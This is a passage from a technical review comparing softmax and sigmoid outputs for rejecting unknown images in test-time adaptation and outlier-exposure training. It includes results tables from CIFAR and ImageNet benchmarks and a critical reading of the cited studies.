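Minimising softmax entropy has the same effect on the recognised cat and Image 2, because the gaps between the logits are the same in both images. Minimising the yes-or-no entropies raises the cat logit for the recognised cat and lowers it for Image 2. This doesn't help with the teapot, whose cat logit is positive, so sigmoids protect the network only from unknown images that it would already reject at a threshold of 0.5.

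The same rule can harm known images. A badly blurred photo of a cat whose logits are all negative also moves towards rejection. The images share γ and β, so the pushes from the whole batch combine, and with 1,000 classes the many negative logits could outweigh the positive ones. If 999 wrong classes each have a logit of −6.9, each contributes a downward push of only 0.007, but together they contribute 6.9, while a positive logit never contributes more than 0.22. Answering "no" to every class for every image would reduce the entropy to zero, just as assigning every image to the same class would with a softmax.

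### Li and Shelhamer's comparison

Li and Shelhamer started from a softmax network trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last layer for sigmoid outputs. Accuracy on clean images was 93.91% with softmax and 93.90% with sigmoids. They then used the sigmoid version of entropy as the adaptation loss. The switch added no noticeable running time.

Accuracy reportedly fell to 89.28% when sigmoids replaced the softmax without retraining. This is puzzling, because that change cannot affect which class has the highest output. Something else must have differed, such as a minimum output for accepting a label.

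Half of every batch consisted of unknown images. On CIFAR-10-C, Li and Shelhamer restored the original network before each new type of corruption.

They also tested SAR, a more conservative version of Tent from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Niu and colleagues had observed that a few images with very large gradients can make the network assign every image to the same class. SAR skips images whose entropy is above a fixed threshold. It also favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy, and restores the original γ and β if the average entropy drops too low.

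UniEnt, the method of Gao and colleagues, tries to identify the unknown images. It computes the cosine between each image's features in the original network and each class vector. It then fits two bell curves to each image's highest cosine, taken across all images, and treats images in the lower group as unknown. It lowers the softmax entropy for images it presumes are known and raises it for those it presumes are unknown.

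| Adaptation and output | Accuracy, SVHN-C unknown | AUROC | OSCR | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C unknown | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, softmax | 81.74% | 0.779 | 0.684 | 81.74% | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| None, sigmoids | 81.49% | 0.806 | 0.710 | 81.49% | 0.784 | 0.693 |
| Tent, softmax | 85.26% | 0.700 | 0.637 | 87.23% | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Tent, sigmoids | 85.08% | 0.830 | 0.747 | 86.05% | 0.814 | 0.744 |
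| SAR, softmax | 85.46% | 0.809 | 0.733 | 86.77% | 0.803 | 0.736 |
| SAR, sigmoids | 84.92% | 0.834 | 0.753 | 86.15% | 0.818 | 0.750 |
| UniEnt, softmax | 84.64% | 0.872 | 0.774 | 85.61% | 0.815 | 0.740 |

With house numbers as the unknown images, replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs raised Tent's AUROC by 0.130 and lowered its accuracy by 0.18 points. OSCR, which counts only correctly labelled known images, rose by 0.109, so most of the gain also applies to systems that must label the images they accept. Rejection was still poor, with an FPR95 of 72%, compared with 83% for softmax.

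Most of the sigmoid network's AUROC advantage over the softmax network arose during adaptation. Before adaptation, its AUROC was 0.027 higher. Tent then lowered the softmax network's AUROC by 0.079 and raised the sigmoid network's by 0.024.

This agrees with the gradients above, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid entropy steps improved rejection. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the new μ and σ alone raised the softmax network's AUROC by 0.025, about as much as Tent raised the sigmoid network's. The sigmoid network's gain may therefore have come from its new μ and σ, with the entropy steps doing no harm. Li and Shelhamer don't report a test of a sigmoid network with only the new μ and σ, which would show whether the entropy steps helped.

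They don't name the confidence score behind these AUROC values either. Their results for the unadapted softmax network match those of Gao and colleagues to within 0.01 percentage points on all four measures, so they probably used the energy score too.

### Sigmoids compared with filtering

SAR gained less from sigmoids than Tent did: its AUROC rose by 0.025 for house numbers and 0.015 for CIFAR-100-C. SAR's softmax version was already much better than Tent's, so the sigmoids had less damage to prevent. Li and Shelhamer also retuned SAR's learning rate and entropy threshold for the sigmoids, which may have given the sigmoid version a slight advantage.

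UniEnt rejected house numbers better than either sigmoid method. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100-C, Tent with sigmoids did about as well as UniEnt, even though it does not try to find the unknown images. Its AUROC was 0.814, against 0.815 for UniEnt, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

Restoring the network before each corruption may have lowered UniEnt's score. Its AUROC on house numbers was 0.872 in this test but 0.923 when Gao and colleagues let it adapt without interruption. Tent with a softmax scored higher with the resets (0.700) than without them (0.654). Li and Shelhamer did not test the sigmoid version on CIFAR-10-C without resets.

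Gao and colleagues also separated the effects of UniEnt's two parts. Lowering the entropy only for presumed known images raised Tent's AUROC from 0.654 to 0.818. Also raising the entropy for presumed unknown images increased the AUROC to 0.923 but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

This last step would need to be changed for sigmoid outputs. Raising the entropy of a softmax evens out the probabilities, which lowers the largest one. Raising the yes-or-no entropy of each sigmoid output would pull every output towards 0.5. An unknown image whose outputs were all near zero would then become harder to reject. A sigmoid version of UniEnt would need to push the outputs for unknown images towards zero instead.

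Filters also make many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tried every possible entropy threshold for separating known from unknown images, and even the best sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. In Li and Shelhamer's test, the filter that SAR uses to choose images for its updates rejected only 9% of the house numbers.

### How the confidence score changes the result

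Li and Shelhamer also measured *mixed accuracy*, the mean of the percentage of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly and the percentage of unknown images that it refuses. A system that refuses everything scores 50. For each method, they chose the threshold with the highest mixed accuracy, once using entropy as the confidence score and once using the largest output. Tuning the thresholds on four other types of corruption gave the same choices.

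| Unknown images | Adaptation | Entropy: softmax | Entropy: sigmoids | Largest output: softmax | Largest output: sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN-C | Tent | 64.99 | 61.41 | 62.02 | 74.78 |
| SVHN-C | SAR | 72.29 | 72.74 | 69.38 | 71.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 69.17 | 66.62 | 65.52 | 71.33 |
| CIFAR-100-C | SAR | 72.80 | 72.36 | 69.53 | 70.46 |

For Tent, sigmoids do better than the softmax when the score is the largest output and worse when it is entropy. Sigmoid entropy is low both when one output is near 1 and the rest are near 0, and when all outputs are near 0, as the earlier comparison of the recognised cat with Image 2 showed. Adaptation makes this worse because it lowers the entropy of both kinds of image. Li and Shelhamer found that the entropies of known and unknown images formed two overlapping peaks, while a single threshold on the largest output separated the images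 more cleanly.

A system can use whichever score suits its output, so a fair comparison uses the better score for each output type. On this basis, sigmoids raise Tent's mixed accuracy by 9.8 points with house numbers and 2.2 points with CIFAR-100-C. For SAR, the differences are +0.5 and −0.4 points, so the advantage disappears. UniEnt's best results, 77.46 and 74.48, are higher than those of Tent and SAR with either output type.

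Tent with sigmoids scores 74.78, but it correctly names fewer known images than the softmax version. At the threshold that gives this score, it correctly names 69.9% of known images and refuses 79.7% of house numbers. The softmax version, at its own best threshold for the largest output, correctly names 74.8% and refuses only 49.2%.

### ImageNet

The results are much worse with more classes. Li and Shelhamer tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O and were corrupted for the ImageNet-C test. On ImageNet-C, the network adapted through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

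| Images and adaptation | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sigmoids | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, sigmoids | OSCR, softmax | OSCR, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, none | 18.2% | 15.1% | 0.435 | 0.460 | 0.120 | 0.098 |
| ImageNet-C, Tent | 5.6% | 7.0% | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet-C, SAR | 26.3% | 25.7% | 0.410 | 0.478 | 0.144 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet-R, Tent | 40.96% | 33.29% | 0.514 | 0.566 | 0.292 | 0.244 |
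| ImageNet-R, SAR | 39.48% | 33.66% | 0.460 | 0.570 | 0.264 | 0.248 |

On ImageNet-C, every AUROC in the table is worse than guessing. Sigmoids brought the values closer to 0.5, which is of no practical use.

Tent made both networks less accurate than they were without adaptation. Its accuracy was only 9.6% with the softmax and 9.9% with sigmoids even when the stream contained no unknown images, so those images were not the main cause. Tent can also improve accuracy on ImageNet-C. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, using the same kind of unknown images, and accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.8%, although the AUROC was still only 0.513.

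SAR did not collapse, so it gives a better comparison on ImageNet-C. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, sigmoids improved its AUROC and OSCR but lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. However, Li and Shelhamer report softmax accuracies of both 26.3% and 31.0% for what appears to be the same test. With the higher figure, the drop would be 5.3 points.

Sigmoids made SAR's accuracy steadier on streams with many unknown images. When the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% with the softmax but only from 26.2% to 24.9% with sigmoids. When whole batches of unknown images arrived between batches of known ones, accuracy stayed at about 26% with sigmoids but varied between 14% and 21% with the softmax.

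On ImageNet-R, Tent's AUROC rose by 0.052 with sigmoids, while its OSCR fell by 0.048. The chance that a known image outscores an unknown one rose only from 0.71 to 0.73 for images the network labelled correctly, but from 0.38 to 0.48 for those it mislabelled. The higher AUROC therefore comes mostly from greater confidence in images that the network gets wrong.

### The cost in accuracy

Li and Shelhamer write that using sigmoids lowers Tent's accuracy by less than 1% in most cases. Their tables support this only in the sense that most of the individual results meet that limit. Many of the results come from ImageNet-C, where sigmoids appear to raise accuracy, but Tent does much worse there, with or without sigmoids, than a network that does not adapt.

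In the tests where Tent did not collapse, sigmoids lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.2 points with house numbers as the unknown images, 0.8 with no unknown images, and 1.2 with CIFAR-100-C. They lowered it by 7.7 points on ImageNet-R. Li and Shelhamer also describe the improvement in rejection as consistent, but OSCR fell on ImageNet-R. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call the gain a trade-off that sacrifices accuracy on known classes.

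The losses on ImageNet probably come partly from the retraining. On ImageNet-C, the sigmoid network was already 3.1 points less accurate before any adaptation, and Li and Shelhamer report matched accuracies on clean images only for CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues, who trained whole networks from scratch, found almost no such drop in accuracy. Fitting a new last layer to features that a network learned with a softmax may work for ten classes but not for a thousand. None of the studies described here tested Tent under these conditions on a network trained with sigmoids from the start.

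### Later methods

Most research on adaptation with unknown images has kept the softmax and improved the filter. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023), the first paper on the problem, proposes skipping images for which adaptation has lowered the network's confidence in the label it originally assigned. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, compare features with the class vectors, as UniEnt does, but also let the vectors move towards the new images.

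Zhao and colleagues replaced UniEnt's entropy increase with a loss that shortens the features of presumed unknown images. They also turn the features of presumed known images towards their class centres, so that confidence can rise without longer features. Added to Tent, their method reached an AUROC of 0.938 on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, but only 0.574 on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O. The difficulty at ImageNet scale is therefore not specific to sigmoids.

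The most recent of these methods makes some use of the information that a softmax discards. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, combine the cosine comparison with a score based on

T = K + log(1 + exp(z_1)) + … + log(1 + exp(z_K))

Apart from the constant K, this is the multi-label energy described earlier, so it depends on the common level of the logits. The method treats an image with a low T as more uncertain. The network still has a softmax output, and the method lowers its entropy for images it classifies as known from the combined score and raises it for those it classifies as unknown.

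The method of Hu and colleagues, when added to Tent, reached an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, compared with 0.922 for UniEnt in the same test. They did not test a network with sigmoid outputs, and they warn that their score is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

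## Training either output with examples of unknown images

Training with CE or BCE normally uses only images of known classes, so the network has to extrapolate to unknown images. A developer can add *outside images*, which show none of the known classes, to the training set. These give the network examples from which to learn P(known | x), the probability that image x shows any known class.

### Three targets for an outside image

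Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed pushing the softmax outputs for outside images towards 1/K for every class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied this loss to a large, varied collection of real photographs and called the method *Outlier Exposure*. For an outside image, the loss is

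equal-probability loss = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K

The gradient of this loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K, which sums to zero over the classes, as the CE gradient does. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the loss is minimised when all the logits are equal, whatever value they share.

Sigmoid outputs allow a different target, which is "no" for every class:

all-"no" loss = log(1 + exp(z_1)) + … + log(1 + exp(z_K))

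This is BCE for an image with no true class. The gradient for each logit is s_k, which is always positive, so every step lowers every logit. The formula is the same as for the multi-label energy described earlier, but here it is used as a loss instead of a confidence score.

The table applies both losses to outside images with different logits. Each push is the negative of the gradient.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Equal-probability loss | Push on the logits | All-"no" loss | Push on the logits |
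|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −3 | 2.72 | −0.61, +0.29, +0.33 | 2.49 | −0.88, −0.27, −0.05 |
| −2, −8, −9 | 4.34 | −0.66, +0.33, +0.33 | 0.13 | −0.12, −0.0003, −0.0001 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 15.02 | −0.99, −0.99, −0.99 |
| −5, −5, −5 | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 |

The second image already has a low sigmoid output for every class, so the all-"no" loss hardly changes those outputs. The equal-probability loss is higher for this image than for any other, and it raises the dog and truck logits. This loss is at its minimum of log 3, or 1.10, for both of the last two images, although the third image has a sigmoid output of 0.99 for all three classes. A system trained with this loss would reject the third image if it used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but might accept it if it used the maximum logit.

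The third option is to add a class for unknown images, so that the softmax has K + 1 outputs, and to label every unknown training image with that class. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all unknown images into one region of feature space, even if they have little in common. If the training target is instead equal probabilities for the K known classes, an unknown image can share features with a known class as long as its feature vector is short.

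A softmax network can also learn from losses that do not use the probabilities. The paper that introduced the energy score also proposed *energy fine-tuning*, which adds a penalty when a known image's energy score is below one margin or an outside image's score is above a second, lower margin. Lowering an outside image's score lowers all of its logits, much as the all-"no" loss does. A softmax network can therefore learn to use the common level to separate known from unknown images.

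### The same underlying quantities

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that several of these methods estimate the same two quantities. Let r be P(known | x), here the share of known images among all training images that look like x. As before, q_k is the share of class k among the known ones. Averaged over the images that look like x, the loss for Outlier Exposure is

−(sum of (r·q_k + (1 − r)/K)·log p_k over all K classes)

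The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when each p_k equals its weight:

p_k = r·q_k + (1 − r)/K

When a classifier has an extra class for unknown images, its ideal outputs are r·q_k for each known class and 1 − r for the extra class. In energy fine-tuning, the ideal energy score rises in proportion to r while the softmax outputs stay at q_k. Both targets can be met because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the softmax outputs.

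Bitterwolf and colleagues did not analyse sigmoids with the all-"no" target, but the argument extends to them. Among images that look like x, the share with the target "yes" for class k is r·q_k, so the ideal sigmoid output is

s_k = r·q_k

This is also the ideal output for class k with an added class. The K ideal sigmoid outputs now sum to r. They summed to 1 before because r is always 1 without outside images.

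The table gives the largest ideal output for four kinds of image in a classifier with three known classes.

| Image | r | Largest q_k | Equal-probability softmax | Added class or sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2% chance of any known class | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Known, but equally likely to be any class | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Certainly unknown | 0 | any | 0.33 | 0 |

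The equal-probability softmax cannot separate the last two rows. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side gets equal probabilities. Poker chips, if used as the outside images, also get equal probabilities. An added class easily separates coins from chips, as would ideal sigmoids with the all-"no" target.

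In theory, training with outside images removes the main argument for sigmoids, because a softmax with an extra class can represent "none of these" equally well. Only the equal-probability target loses some of the information. But the ideal outputs don't show how well a real network learns each target, and r depends on which outside images the developer chose.

### Results with matched training

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same network with each method, using about nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection as outside images. All methods used the same training schedule except energy fine-tuning, which continued training an ordinary network for ten epochs. Another method gives an ordinary softmax network an extra yes-or-no output for "known" and multiplies that output by the largest softmax output. The average AUROC covers seven sets of unknown images for CIFAR-10 and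 six for CIFAR-100, none of them from OpenImages.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Average AUROC | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Average AUROC | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside images, MSP | 95.16% | 0.919 | 0.896 | 77.16% | 0.821 | 0.761 |
| Equal probabilities, MSP | 95.06% | 0.973 | 0.900 | 77.19% | 0.904 | 0.760 |
| Added class, 1 − its output | 95.21% | 0.950 | 0.796 | 77.61% | 0.884 | 0.605 |
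| Added class, largest known-class output | 95.21% | 0.972 | 0.905 | 77.61% | 0.905 | 0.749 |
| Separate "known" output, product | 95.28% | 0.973 | 0.897 | 77.35% | 0.907 | 0.755 |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy score | 94.13% | 0.932 | 0.769 | 73.47% | 0.887 | 0.711 |

Average AUROC was almost the same for equal probabilities, the added class with its largest known-class output, and the separate "known" output, and accuracy changed little with all three. Across five combinations of known classes and outside images, their average FPR95 was between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% without training on outside images.

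The choice of score affected the results more than the choice among these three methods. With an added class, the extra output alone is poor at detecting unknown images that resemble the known ones, with an AUROC of only 0.796 for CIFAR-100 images. It estimates r, which depends entirely on the outside images. The largest known-class output reached 0.905. It estimates r·q_k, which also reflects uncertainty between known classes. For the same reason, the largest sigmoid output should be a better score than the sum of the sigmoid outputs.

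Training on outside images can also improve rejection by changing the network's features. In the network with the separate "known" output, the softmax was trained only on known images, but its MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.955 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.919 for the ordinary network. There was no such gain on CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the all-"no" target in 2018. They took their outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR was drawn, and removed the CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10, training with these outside images raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 with softmax outputs and from 0.888 to 0.971 with sigmoids. Both gains are above 0.08, while the two outputs differ by only 0.007 after this training. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that sigmoids and added classes are less competitive than a softmax trained towards equal probabilities.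 Bitterwolf and colleagues later found no such disadvantage for an added class. The evidence for sigmoids is a single average on ten classes and doesn't include accuracy on known images.

### Apple leaves again

Shah also trained the apple-leaf classifier with outside images, including 1,600 from ImageNet-O. The table compares four such models with the sigmoid model trained without them.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, textures | AUROC, cars | FPR95, flowers |
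|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids, no outside images | 0.942 | 0.794 | 0.844 | 0.751 | 74.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.933 | 0.873 | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 21.2% |
| WOODS | 0.916 | 0.762 | 0.874 | 0.777 | 84.7% |
| Added class | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.1% |

Outlier Exposure had a slightly higher AUROC on flowers than the sigmoid model but a worse FPR95. It was clearly better on textures and cars.

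WOODS trains on an unlabelled mixture of known and outside images, such as a system might collect in use. It is trained to reject as much of the mixture as possible while limiting both the share of labelled leaves it rejects and the classification loss. On flowers it did worse than the sigmoids, with balanced accuracy 0.026 lower.

Energy fine-tuning did much better than the sigmoids on all three sets, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.019. In one example, a diseased leaf had an energy score of 9.4, while a flower scored 1.4 because all its logits were low. The fine-tuning also changed the features. A score based on the distance to the most similar training images had an AUROC on flowers of 0.81 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after.

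The added-class model rejected unknown images almost perfectly and had the highest accuracy of the five. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it needs labelled outside images from the start, but Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images. The added-class model started from ImageNet weights and had six sigmoid outputs, including one for "unknown", trained with BCE. The other two methods fine-tuned the softmax classifier at a low learning rate. Bitterwolf and colleagues found only small differences when they matched the training, so much of the gap here probably comes from the training procedure.

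The task may also be unusually easy for an added class, because apple leaves are much more alike than the classes of CIFAR or ImageNet. The 1,600 training images could still include flowers or cars, even though the test datasets are separate from ImageNet-O.

The results show that training with outside images can help far more than switching to sigmoids does. Shah did not train sigmoids with the all-"no" target, so it is unknown whether they would benefit more from those images than a softmax would.

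### Flattening useful differences

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (*AOE*, 2026) argue that the equal-probability target removes useful information about how an unknown image relates to the known classes. In their example, the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the unknown image shows a school bus. A bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the target gives all three classes the same probability. They prove that training towards this target shrinks the differences between the logits, an effect they call *over-softening*.

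They also derive a formula in which shrinking these differences first improves the separation of known from unknown images and then worsens it. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the separation, so it can't prove that a real network would do worse.

Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) replaces the equal target probabilities with a flattened version of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a learned temperature T between 1 and 10 and applies the softmax. For the logits 2, −1 and −3, the network's softmax outputs are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. With T = 4, the target becomes 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 instead of 0.33 for each class, so the push on the cat logit is −0.38 instead of −0.61.

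AOE recomputes this target at every step. When T is above 1, the target is flatter than the current prediction unless all the logits are already equal. The loss on outside images therefore still pushes the probabilities towards being equal, but less strongly.

The all-"no" loss can keep a bus closer to a truck than to a cat or dog without such a correction. With logits of −9, −8 and −5 for cat, dog and truck, the loss is only 0.007, although the truck logit is well above the others. Wan and colleagues did not test sigmoids, so it's unknown whether this helps in practice.

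One comparison of AOE with Outlier Exposure and an added class used ResNet-18 networks. The outside images came from 597 other classes for the CIFAR networks. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they came from the remaining 800.

| Known classes | Training | ID accuracy | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outside images | 95.06% | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 94.63% | 0.948 | 0.960 |
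| CIFAR-10 | Added class | 93.83% | 0.948 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 94.79% | 0.956 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | No outside images | 77.25% | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 76.84% | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | Added class | 75.96% | 0.889 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 76.90% | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | No outside images | 86.37% | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier Exposure | 85.78% | 0.845 | 0.882 |
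| 200 ImageNet classes | Added class | 86.27% | 0.842 | 0.898 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | AOE | 86.49% | 0.856 | 0.892 |

AOE improved on Outlier Exposure by about 0.01 in most tests. The largest gain, 0.046, was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. A fixed temperature of 4.5 gave most of that gain (0.855), though results varied widely between runs. AOE made no difference on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

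### Unknown images unlike the training examples

A network trained with outside images may learn to reject only images like those. In early tests, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outside images. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.466 to 0.999, but on two kinds of photograph it had not seen in training, AUROC fell from 0.396 to 0.318 and from 0.407 to 0.348. In the reverse arrangement, however, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outside images reached at least 0.999 on all four test sets, three of which it had never seen.

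Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with handwritten digits. Training with letters as outside images also helped the classifier reject photographs, but training with photographs did not help it reject letters. They attribute this to the letters' resemblance to digits.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 as examples of unknown images, and tested it on the other half. At a threshold that accepted 10% of the unknown images, equal-probability training raised the share of known images classified correctly from 51% to 59%. With house numbers as the unknown images, the share fell from 65% to 62%. Adding a class for unknown images raised the share in both tests, to 60% and 70% respectively.

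Variety in the outside images helps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected unknown images better with 30 outside classes from CIFAR-100 than with ten, though using more than 50 added little. A house-number classifier trained with varied photographs also learned to reject emojis and street-sign letters. But when the outside images were known images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and rejected new kinds of image no better than before. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise, which it did perfectly, but it averaged an AUROC of 0.459 on seven other kinds of unknown image.

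Training with even millions of varied photographs may not help a classifier reject unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones. In the matched tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.821 to 0.904, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images stayed at 0.76. The average rose because of gains on easier images, such as classrooms and artificial noise.

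On the 200 ImageNet classes, Wan and colleagues found the opposite weakness. All three methods trained with outside images were slightly better than the ordinary softmax network at rejecting near-OOD images but worse at rejecting far-OOD images. T2FNorm, another way of training a softmax network, used no outside images and scored 0.934 on the far-OOD images, higher than all three.

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary softmax training, equal-probability training and an added class, each combined with five ways of scoring images. They used three sets of ImageNet classes, with separate unknown classes for training and testing. Equal-probability training improved almost all the scores. Most combinations worked well on new images of the unknown classes used in training but tended to do poorly on unknown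 classes absent from training.
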